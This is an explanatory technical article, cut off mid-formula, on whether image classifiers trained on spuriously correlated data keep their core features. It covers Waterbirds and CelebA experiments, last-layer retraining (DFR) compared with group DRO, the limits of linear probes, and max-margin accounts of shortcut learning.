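# Rich pretrained features and whether core features survive training on spurious correlations

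## The claim and how it can be tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which learn their weights, the adjustable numbers inside them, from labelled examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, over the training data. A network may do badly on a rare kind of picture and still have a low average loss. This tends to happen when the training data contain a misleading pattern that predicts the label there but not elsewhere.

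The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and placing them on backgrounds from another. Each image is labelled "waterbird" (gulls, pelicans, mallards) or "landbird". In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The bird's shape is the core feature, meaning a property of the input that determines the label and stays predictive when conditions change. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general.

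Label and background together sort the images into four groups. The two in which bird and background match are large, and the other two are small. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest test accuracy over all groups. Sagawa and colleagues' ERM network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their share of the training data, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The network classified every training image correctly, so whatever it used to fit the rare ones did not carry over to new images.

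One explanation starts with how such networks are built. All the layers except the last form the feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called the representation. In ResNet-50, the widely used image network in this experiment, the vector has 2,048 numbers. The last layer, called the head, is a linear layer that computes a score for each label by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Before it was trained on the birds, the network already had weights from training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. That earlier stage is called pretraining, and continuing the training on the birds is called fine-tuning.

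Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argued that the features in a network trained on spurious correlations are mostly fine. In a bird classifier, on their account, the representation contains both the bird and the background, but the last layer gives the background too much weight.

Around 2018 to 2020, the usual diagnosis was instead that networks fail because they learn the wrong features. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. The network fails on cows on a beach because it has learned to classify landscapes. The paper's remedy was to learn a representation on which the same head is best in every environment. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in pictures from one country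 and 90% in pictures from another. If the representation includes grass, the best head will generally differ between the two countries, so requiring the same head to be best for both favors a representation that leaves grass out.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many failures of this kind under the term "shortcuts", meaning decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. This definition covers a network's behaviour but not what its representation contains. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, noted that a network might learn the wrong features, or it might learn good ones and put a poor linear predictor on top. As far as they knew, nobody had directly tested which of these happens.

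The newer account is really three claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

1. Pretraining supplies the core features. The representation separates bird shapes before the network has met a single biased image.
2. Training on biased data does not erase them.
3. The remaining fault lies in the head, so a new head on the same representation repairs it.

If a new head repairs the network, that is good evidence that the representation contained the bird's shape, but the network may have learned the shape in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, therefore varied pretraining separately, and added satellite images and chest X-rays to their tests because these look very different from ImageNet images. Pretraining could also supply the shape and fine-tuning then damage it, in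 which case the remedy is to protect the feature extractor. Or the shape may remain only weakly represented, in which case a new head would remove some errors but no head could remove them all.

### A representation with two coordinates

A toy example shows precisely how a bad head differs from a missing feature. The representation consists of two numbers, *c* for the shape of the bird and *s* for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The core coordinate *c* always equals the label, while the spurious coordinate *s* equals it in 95% of the images. A head is a pair of weights (*a*, *b*) that predicts "waterbird" when *a·c* + *b·s* is positive.

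The head (1, 2) computes 1 + 2 = 3 on a waterbird over water and correctly predicts "waterbird". On a waterbird on land it computes 1 − 2 = −1 and predicts "landbird". The signs are reversed for landbirds, so the head scores 95% on average and 0% in both minority groups. On the same representation, the head (2, 1) computes 2 − 1 = 1 for the waterbird on land and is always right. If *c* is deleted, a head that has only *s* cannot beat chance on balanced data, where all four groups are equally large, because the background agrees with the label half the time.

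With coordinates this clean, ERM would not settle on (1, 2), since (2, 1) has a lower average loss. That changes if the extractor registers the shape imperfectly, so that the first coordinate is *c* plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The head with the lowest average logistic loss (the usual loss for a linear classifier) then weights each coordinate by the evidence it carries: 2 for the shape and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the background, or (1, 1.47) after rescaling. The background gets more weight because it is the better predictor in the biased data. On balanced data the background carries no information and the best head is (1, 0).

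| Representation | Head | Average, biased data | Minority groups | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* and *s* | (1, 2) | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| *c* and *s* | (2, 1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| noisy *c*, and *s* | (1, 1.47) | 96% | 32% | 66% |
| noisy *c*, and *s* | (1, 0) | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| *s* only | any positive weight | 95% | 0% | 50% |

The top and bottom rows are identical. A network that has the core feature but underweights it can make exactly the same predictions as one that never had it. Group accuracies therefore can't distinguish the older diagnosis from the newer one, but fitting a new head can. Kirichenko and colleagues do this with deep feature reweighting (DFR), which fits the head on held-out images in which all groups are equally represented. The two rows with noise show a partial repair. The new head raises accuracy on the minority groups from 32% to 84% and lowers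 average accuracy on the biased data somewhat, but the extractor limits further improvement.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to a frozen representation to find out what the representation contains. If the probe predicts a feature accurately on new data, the feature is decodable. Accuracy on the training data is not enough to show this. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 visual concepts to a late layer of a pretrained ResNet-50, with 100 images per concept. Because the layer has far more dimensions than there were images per concept, every probe separated its training images perfectly.

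A feature can be decodable without the network using it. In the toy example, the head (0, 1) does not use *c* at all, but a probe would still find *c* in the representation. Testing whether a model depends on a feature requires an intervention, such as removing the decoded direction from the representation and measuring how the output changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) traces this method to work by Elazar and colleagues. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a probe that decodes whether the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct treats a statement as true or false. Switching off the probe components that also affected the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of the outputs. Switching off as many components that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and random ones flipped 1%.

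This limitation is serious for claims about how a model reasons. It matters less here, because the claim being tested is that the bird's shape is available and the head uses it too little.

A more worrying problem is that a probe is itself a classifier trained on data, so it can learn a shortcut of its own. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, gives the example of a probe meant to locate the target object. If the only target in its training data was a red mug, the probe may just locate the red mug. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how far this can go. They trained a probe for a concept such as horses, collected pictures without horses that the probe wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those pictures labelled as horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, the second probes reached 74% accuracy despite being trained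 without any real examples of their concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Presumably the second horse probe had learned to detect things that tend to surround a horse.

Even a perfect score does not rule this out. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, considers a target *T* and a nuisance *N*, each either 0 or 1, and compares two scores for *T*. One is *T* itself, and the other is *T* + *αN*, with *α* between 0 and 1. Both rank every positive case above every negative one, but only the second changes when *N* alone changes. The head (2, 1) above is like the second score, since it is always right but still partly depends on the background. Klein then trained probes on language models to predict sentiment about service in restaurant reviews, using data in which sentiment about food matched it 90% of the time. For probes on Qwen2.5-7B that were as accurate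 as the best one, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between the two classes. Most of the systematic effect disappeared when the training data no longer linked the two attributes, though some of it remained in the restaurant reviews.

This is why fitting a new head requires group-balanced data. A probe for bird type trained on the original Waterbirds images would inherit the bias it is meant to diagnose. But balancing only protects against spurious features that someone has labeled.

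A probe's score has to be compared with a baseline, and the right baseline depends on the claim. To attribute a feature to pretraining, one needs the score of the same architecture with random weights. To attribute a gain or loss to fine-tuning, one needs the score of the pretrained network before it was trained on the task. A high score is hard to interpret without these baselines, as a study from October 2026 shows.

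Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, start from an old theoretical result about networks with random weights. Such a network still transforms its input in a rich, nonlinear way, and if the resulting vector is long enough, some weighted sum of its entries approximates almost any smooth function of the image. A sufficiently wide random network therefore passes the probe test without learning anything. To test whether this matters at realistic sizes, they drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, with four people and two animals per scene, and used a linear probe to recover the twelve position coordinates from DINOv3-B/16, an image network pretrained without labels. They measured R², the share of the variation in position that the probe predicts, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

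The pretrained network reached 0.88 and a randomly initialized copy 0.33, apparently a clear win for pretraining. But much of the gap came from a setting of the probe. Linear probes usually carry a penalty on large weights, and since the random network's features vary far less, reading them out takes larger weights, so the same penalty hit them harder. With the penalty tuned separately for each network, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66. The random network continued to lag on the small animals. Elsewhere the picture was more awkward still:

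| Images | Network | Pretrained | Random weights | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon scenes | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.995 |
| Cartoon scenes | ResNet-50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 3D Shapes (simple solids) | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.998 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| CelebA (photographs of faces) | DINOv3-B/16 | 0.39 | 0.07 | not measured |

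An untrained ResNet-50 did slightly better than the pretrained one, and a probe on shrunken raw pixels did best of all on the cartoon scenes. Reporting only the 0.91 would have credited pretraining with information that a linear probe could already read from the image. The result is probably different for photographs. On the faces, where the probe predicted 40 attributes such as hair colour, the gap between pretrained and random networks is wide, though those probes used the fixed penalty that handicaps random networks.

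Pretraining changed the representation of the cartoon scenes more than the ordinary probe shows. Kutluozen and colleagues also predicted the representation from the positions, which explained 19% of its variation for DINOv3-B/16 and 2% with random weights. When they fitted a probe on one drawing style and applied it to the other, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 for the pretrained network and 0.10 for the random one. This last test is the closest to the problem of the birds because it measures whether a readout still works when everything around the feature changes.

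They conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. It is not necessary because a network can pack more features into its vector than the vector has dimensions, and a linear probe may then miss some of them. Such misses matter little for the claim about the head, because the head is also linear and a new head can't use a feature that no linear readout can recover.

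## Bird and face photographs: retraining only the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested their account on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. In CelebA the label is hair colour, blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is the person's gender. Both datasets include validation images, which are labelled images that the network does not train on and that researchers normally use to choose its settings. Izmailov and colleagues list the size of each group:

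| Dataset | Group | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Waterbirds | landbirds on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbirds | waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 |
| CelebA | non-blond women | 71,629 | 8,535 |
| CelebA | non-blond men | 66,874 | 8,276 |
| CelebA | blond women | 22,880 | 2,874 |
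| CelebA | blond men | 1,387 | 182 |

Kirichenko and colleagues list the Waterbirds group sizes under the wrong group names in their text, so waterbirds over water appears to be the largest group. The table matches Sagawa and colleagues' original description of the dataset.

Only 2% of the men in CelebA's training set are blond, so a male face is strong evidence against the label "blond". A female face is much weaker evidence, since 24% of the women are blond. Blond men are therefore the group at risk of being misclassified.

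Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, because the training proportions would have left the rare groups too small to measure. As a result, the validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. They could not do the same for CelebA, whose photographs are real, so its validation set keeps roughly the training proportions. This difference matters because DFR learns from the validation images.

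### Removing the background

Before retraining the final layer, Kirichenko and colleagues checked what an ordinary network does when the misleading background disappears. They made several versions of the Waterbirds training set and fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on each. In one version, the background matched the bird in 95% of the images, as in the original. Another left out every mismatched image, raising the match to 100%. A third had matching backgrounds in half the images, and a fourth showed the birds on plain grey. They then tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against grey.

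| Training images | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained on perfectly matched images had never seen a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. It scored 38.4% on its worst group of ordinary images but 94% with the background removed, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds. Its final layer was the same in both tests, so even without retraining, that layer gave the bird's shape enough weight to classify the bird correctly when no background suggested the wrong class.

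The same failure occurred when the task was to name the background and the bird was the spurious feature. A network trained on images in which bird and background always matched scored 36.1% on its worst group of ordinary images but 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. Either feature can therefore cause this failure when the training data tie it to the label, even if the network has no special preference for backgrounds.

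However, a low worst-group score on ordinary images can reflect trouble with busy backgrounds as well as reliance on a shortcut. The network in the bottom row of the table trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned a link between birds and backgrounds from these data. Yet it scored 75.2% on ordinary images, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network trained on the original mix, presumably because the scenery was unfamiliar.

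To see how the two features combine, Kirichenko and colleagues also recorded the network's logit (the raw score the head computes for a label) for each whole test image, for the bird alone and for the background alone. The logit for the whole image was close to the sum of the other two.

In the toy example this is true by construction, and removing the background corrects the biased head's score for a waterbird on land from −1 to +1. Nothing guarantees it in a real network, where the layers before the head are nonlinear and could have merged bird and background into a single feature, such as "typical seabird scene", that no new head could separate. The contributions roughly add up, which suggests that the network keeps bird and background mostly separate until the last layer. Waterbirds may be a favourable case, since its makers pasted the birds onto unrelated scenes.

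### Deep feature reweighting step by step

If the two features arrive at the head separately, a better head should be able to ignore the background. DFR fits one as follows:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the biased training set. This stage needs no group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze all the other layers. Run the validation images through them, save the representation of each image, and rescale each of its numbers to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
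3. Balance the groups. Keep every validation image from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. This gives 4 × 133 = 532 images for Waterbirds and 4 × 182 = 728 for CelebA.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these representations, with an l1 penalty on its weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new random draws, ten times in all, and average the ten sets of weights. The result is the new head.

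Write *zᵢ* for the representation of image *i* and *yᵢ* for its label, +1 or −1. Step 4 then looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimize

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ*(*w*·*zᵢ* + *b*))) + *λ* Σⱼ |*wⱼ*|

The first sum is the usual logistic loss. The second is the l1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to push many of them to exactly zero. Waterbirds needs a penalty like this because there are only 532 images, each represented by 2,048 numbers. Many different heads can fit them perfectly, and some will rely on patterns that appear in the sample by chance. Adding the penalty raised DFR's worst-group accuracy from 87.7% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 86.0% to 88.3% on CelebA.

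The only setting to tune is the penalty strength, *λ*. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the final layer with different values of *λ* on half of the validation images, picked the value with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refitted on all the validation images. Averaging several fits helps because each draw uses only a small part of the larger groups. On CelebA, a single fit reached a worst-group accuracy of about 85%, and the average of three reached 88.6%.

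How the data is balanced may also matter. A new head trained on all the CelebA validation images, with the rare groups sampled more often, reached only 67.7%, although this version also fitted the weights differently from DFR.

### Results against group DRO

The benchmark for DFR was group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to the same two datasets. Group DRO trains the whole network to minimize the loss on the group where that loss is highest. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with a high loss, and scales each update of the network by these weights.

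Group DRO barely worked with standard settings. The network fitted every training image, so the loss of every group fell to almost nothing and the method had little left to correct. Worst-group accuracy was 76.9% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA, where ERM achieved the same figure. Group DRO needed a much stronger penalty on the network's weights, or training that stopped early, so that the network could no longer fit every training image. Sagawa and colleagues also added a term *C*/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* images, because small groups lose more accuracy on new images. The group DRO figures below come from a search over all these settings.

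| Experiment | Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirichenko and colleagues | ERM | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | DFR | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| Sagawa and colleagues | group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |

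The two ERM baselines on Waterbirds are 11 points apart, so each method should be compared with the ERM networks from its own experiment. Both methods lower average accuracy, as in the toy example, with groups again weighted by their share of the training data.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained Waterbirds networks with ERM under eight combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and whether to crop and flip the images at random. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The network that started at 24.1% ended at 88.0%. Retraining the final layer could not have brought these networks so close together if the settings had determined whether a network represented the bird at all.

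They also tried retraining more than the head on the balanced validation images. On Waterbirds, retraining the last two layers gave 93.1%, no better than the head alone, and retraining the whole last block of layers gave 90.7%. On CelebA, every extra layer made the results worse. This is weak evidence that the earlier layers are not the problem, because a few hundred images may be too few to improve those layers even if they need it.

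A stronger test removes the rare groups from the first stage. Kirichenko and colleagues trained extractors on Waterbirds without any mismatched images and on CelebA without any blond men. Worst-group accuracy was 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. They then fitted new heads on a balanced part of the training set, which now included the rare images, and accuracy rose to 89.9% and 89.0%. The extractor had produced a usable representation of waterbirds on land without having trained on any, though this may be largely due to pretraining.

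On CelebA, leaving the blond men out of the extractor's training data worked better than including them. When the extractor had trained on the same blond men later used to fit the head, the result was only 80.7%. A network that has fitted an image perfectly may represent it differently from a new image of the same kind, so a head fitted to the old representations receives unfamiliar ones at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues saw such a shift when they plotted the Waterbirds representations. It did little harm on that dataset, where reusing the training images still gave 90.2%, but they recommend fitting the head on held-out images.

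### What the comparison leaves uneven

DFR needs group labels on held-out images, and every group must be present among them. Group DRO needs group labels on the whole training set and, in practice, on the validation set too, to choose its settings. For CelebA, Group DRO needs labels for all 162,770 training images, whereas DFR needs them only for the 19,867 validation images. Later methods are designed to work without most of these labels.

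By this measure DFR requires less, but it also makes more use of the validation images. Group DRO uses them only to choose between settings, while DFR fits its weights to them. On Waterbirds, this gives DFR another 133 images of waterbirds on land to learn from, when the training set has only 56. DFR's lead over Group DRO, 92.9% to 91.4%, therefore doesn't show that it is the better method.

Two other comparisons are fairer, and in neither is one method clearly ahead on both datasets. The first is between group DRO and heads fitted on training images after an extractor had been trained without the rare groups. Both used the same labelled data. The heads reached 89.9% on Waterbirds and 89.0% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. The second is between DFR and Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that uses the validation set's group labels to learn to guess the groups of the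 training images. Kirichenko and colleagues report 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA for DFR, compared with 89.0% and 89.8% for Spread Spurious Attribute.

Retraining the final layer only has to match group DRO to support the claim about the head. Group DRO adjusts every layer of the network to account for the rare groups. If a new linear layer on top of ordinary ERM features does about as well, then most of group DRO's gains were available without changing the features.

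DFR needs examples from every group, which can rule it out. Izmailov and colleagues used chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in their chest. The drain treats the condition, so a model can use it as a shortcut to the diagnosis. As far as they knew, the data had no images of healthy patients with a drain, so they could not balance the groups and instead fitted the head on all the validation images. The score for the harder group rose only from 68.8 to 71.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

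### Whether group DRO learns better features

The two methods could have equal scores but unequal features, because group DRO might learn a better representation and pair it with an imperfect head. To compare the features separately from the heads, Izmailov and colleagues trained extractors with ERM and with group DRO, discarded all the heads and fitted new ones with DFR. If group DRO learned better features, its extractor should score higher with the new head.

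| Training method | Waterbirds, own head | Waterbirds, after DFR | CelebA, own head | CelebA, after DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, trained to the end | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |

With their own heads, early-stopped group DRO led ERM by 22 points on Waterbirds and by 47 on CelebA. With new heads, ERM was slightly ahead on Waterbirds, at 91.1% to about 90%, and group DRO was slightly ahead on CelebA. Methods that gave small groups or classes more weight during training followed the same pattern on Waterbirds, scoring between 65.4% and 77.4% with their own heads and between 89.1% and 91.3% after DFR.

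DFR could not improve the best group DRO runs, which suggests that their last layers were already close to optimal for their features. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by learning a better last layer.

Early stopping also seems to act on how the final layer weights the features. On Waterbirds, group DRO lost 22 points when trained to the end, but retraining the final layer brought it back to 88.2%, less than two points below the early-stopped version. Most of the harm from long training was therefore in the weighting, though a small part may have been in the features themselves.

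Waterbirds, however, is poorly suited to comparing features. The pretrained network does nearly as well on it before training on any Waterbirds images, and Izmailov and colleagues warn against using the dataset as a main measure of feature learning. Two training methods that start from the same good representation will probably both end with a good one.

CelebA is a better test, because training on the faces does improve the representation. Group DRO keeps a lead of 1.7 points there after DFR, with little variation between its three runs, so it may improve the features slightly. This lead is small compared with the original gap of 47 points.

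They found much the same on satellite photographs, where the task was to name the type of building or land use and the groups were regions of the world. After DFR, the ERM model scored 41.6% in its worst region and the group DRO model 42.5%. Both scores are low, so a shared weakness in the features could still account for many of the errors, and the comparison shows only that group DRO did little to fix it. Results on two text datasets were similar to those on the satellite photographs.

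### When rare examples are very scarce

In all these experiments, the new head was trained on more than fifty images from the smallest group, and usually well over a hundred. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used far fewer to better match conditions in medicine, where labelled images are scarce and the rare groups are tiny. They compared DFR and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of a network's predictions to correct it.

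Four of their five datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images each, with eight training and two validation images in the smallest group. These four included two tasks on CelebA faces and one on breast cancer tissue, but not Waterbirds. The fifth dataset was a natural set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. Their networks were ResNet-18s, which are smaller than ResNet-50, and started from random weights.

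The explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and group DRO. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which goes through the following cycle:

1. An image generator alters each picture just enough to flip the network's prediction.
2. A teacher, either a human expert or an unbiased model in that role, checks whether the true label has changed as well.
3. If it has not, the network was reacting to something irrelevant. The altered picture joins the training set with its original label.
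4. The network trains again on the enlarged set.

For a network that predicts hair colour from gender, this could mean changing a blond woman's face into a man's while keeping the hair blond. The method thus creates examples of the rare groups, which DFR lacks here. The other two methods estimate the direction in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the spurious feature. One removes that direction, and the other trains the network to be less sensitive to it.

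Delzer and Bender point out that the smallest group limits how many images DFR can use from each of the others. If the smallest group has two validation images, the balanced set has only eight, compared with 532 on Waterbirds. So few images may not be typical of their groups. Delzer and Bender also found that the scarcity of validation images from rare groups made tuning unreliable, and this problem affects the rival methods too.

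Getting the group labels was another obstacle. DFR, group DRO and the two methods based on directions all need them, so Delzer and Bender tested each method with the true labels and with labels from an automatic tool. The tool makes a heat map of the pixels behind each prediction and groups the maps into clusters, ideally with one containing the images on which the network used the shortcut. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the imbalance was severe. CFKD needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher who can identify the right answer.

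These results are stronger evidence of DFR's practical limits than evidence against the account behind it. The networks had no pretraining and were trained on only 800 images, so they may have represented the core feature poorly. Alternatively, the representation may have been adequate, but the balanced set was too small to fit a good final layer. CFKD's lead is consistent with both explanations, because CFKD supplies new images and can retrain the whole network. Fitting a final layer to the same frozen extractors with a few hundred images from each group would distinguish between the two explanations.

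## Retraining the final layer without balanced data

DFR requires group labels for the held-out images, and in many applications nobody has identified the groups. Whether it is possible to train a good head without them depends partly on why ordinary training produces a bad one. In the toy example, the background received a large weight because the shape was noisy and the background added information about the label. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why linear classifiers rely on the spurious feature even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly.

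### Why an ordinary head takes the shortcut

If one head classifies every training example correctly, many others usually do too, and the training procedure determines which one is learned. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, approaches the max-margin head if it runs long enough on the logistic loss. The max-margin head has the smallest sum of squared weights among all heads that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

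In the clean version of the toy example, this rule picks the right head. The head (*a*, *b*) must satisfy *a* + *b* ≥ 1 on images where bird and background match and *a* − *b* ≥ 1 where they differ. The smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 0), so the head does not use the background.

The rule fails when some examples are harder than others. Suppose a few birds are half hidden, so that *c* is only 0.2 for a waterbird and −0.2 for a landbird. The large matched groups will contain some of these birds, but the small mismatched groups may contain none. If they contain none, the conditions are 0.2*a* + *b* ≥ 1 for the hard matched images and *a* − *b* ≥ 1 for the mismatched ones. A head that uses only the shape needs *a* = 5, which gives a squared weight of 25. The max-margin head is (5/3, 2/3), which meets both conditions with squared weights that sum to about 3.2. It classifies every training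 image correctly, but it gives a half-hidden waterbird on land a score of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 and so misclassifies it as a landbird.

Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in real images of handwritten digits, where the weights a head needs to separate the classes using only the core features grow with the number of training examples. They suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases. A head can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority and the core features only for the minority. Let *r* be the norm of the weights needed to fit the minority alone, divided by the norm needed to fit all the examples. They proved that the weight on a spurious feature with values ±1 is at least 1 − 2√*r*. If *r* is 0.01, that weight is at least 0.8, and flipping the feature moves the score by at least 1.6, enough to misclassify any example whose score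 was close to 1.

They identified a second effect, which arises because training stops after a finite time. In the clean toy example, the first updates raise the weight of each coordinate according to how often it agrees with the label, so the background gains 0.9 for every 1 that the shape gains. The updates then shrink as the loss falls, and the background's share of the weight fades very slowly, in proportion to 1/ln *t* after training time *t*. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues took image sets without spurious correlation and copied the majority examples until they outnumbered the minority ten to one. Copying examples does not change the max-margin head, but networks trained on the enlarged sets relied more on the spurious feature.

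### The price of a direction

The preference for small weights also favours features that vary a lot. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this with a change of coordinates. First, describe the centred representation by directions that are uncorrelated with each other (the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix). Let *xₖ* be the coordinate along direction *k*, *λₖ* its variance (the eigenvalue) and *wₖ* its weight in the head. Whitening divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so *zₖ* = *xₖ*/√*λₖ*. The scores stay the same if the new weights are *vₖ* = √*λₖ* *wₖ*, because then *vₖzₖ* = *wₖxₖ*. The sum of squared weights becomes

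Σₖ *wₖ*² = Σₖ *vₖ*²/*λₖ*

Here *vₖ* is the change in the score when the feature moves by one standard deviation, and *vₖ*²/*λₖ* is the penalty for this influence. Suppose the shape has variance 1, the background has variance 25, and the two are uncorrelated. The penalty for one unit of influence is 1 through the shape and 1/25 = 0.04 through the background. In biased data the two are correlated, which widens the gap. If the background matches the label in 90% of the examples, the uncorrelated directions have variances of about 25.6 and 0.35. The first direction is almost purely background, and the penalty for the same influence is 73 times as large through the second.

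A low price alone does not explain the failure, since a head that uses only the background misclassifies the minority training examples. Something else has to correct them, and in a long representation random noise can do it. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples, about 100 of them in the minority, with a core feature of variance about 1, a spurious feature of variance about 25 and many noise coordinates. The noise vector of each example had an average squared length of 400. With enough coordinates these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a head can raise the score of one example by *r* through its own noise at a cost of about *r*²/400. A rough calculation with these settings gives the following costs:

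| Head | Cost of shape | Cost of background | Cost of noise, 100 minority examples | Total | Score of a new minority example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Background only | 0 | 0.04 | 1 | 1.04 | −1 |
| Half of each | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0 |

The mixed head has by far the smallest weight norm. It fits the training data perfectly, but the noise it uses to classify the minority training examples correctly doesn't help on new minority examples, where the head does no better than chance.

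### New heads without group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested a simpler alternative to DFR. They split the training data at random, trained the network on one part and retrained the final layer on the other, sampling equally from each class but ignoring groups. This used no extra data and no group labels, even for choosing settings. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17% higher than for a class-balanced ERM network trained on all the data. They called this gain a "free lunch" because the data used for retraining was as short of rare groups as the rest.

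For their main comparison, they instead refitted the head on half of the validation set. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used two text datasets: CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, and MultiNLI, where it is to tell whether one sentence contradicts another. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Group labels for fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
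|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | none | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New head, classes balanced | none | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| New head, from disagreements | none | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR, their version | held-out data | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

The method in the third row continues training the old head on a small set of held-out examples where the finished network disagrees with a copy saved earlier in training. These examples come disproportionately from the rare groups. The method needs class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data, though LaBonte and colleagues still used some group labels to choose its settings.

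The Waterbirds results overstate how well the class-balanced head works, because the dataset's validation images are already balanced within each class. Balancing the classes therefore gives every group a quarter of the data. In CelebA, the same step raises the share of blond men only from 0.9% to about 3%, and the class-balanced head stays 13 points behind DFR.

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, uses the network's own mistakes to find the rare groups. It trains the network on 80% of the training data and refits the head on the other 20%. The split matters because the network fits nearly all the images it trained on, whereas its errors on new images fall mostly on the minority. If *p̂ᵢ* is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label of held-out image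 *i*, the image receives the weight

*μᵢ* = *β*(*yᵢ*) exp(−*γp̂ᵢ*) / Σⱼ *β*(*yⱼ*) exp(−*γp̂ⱼ*)

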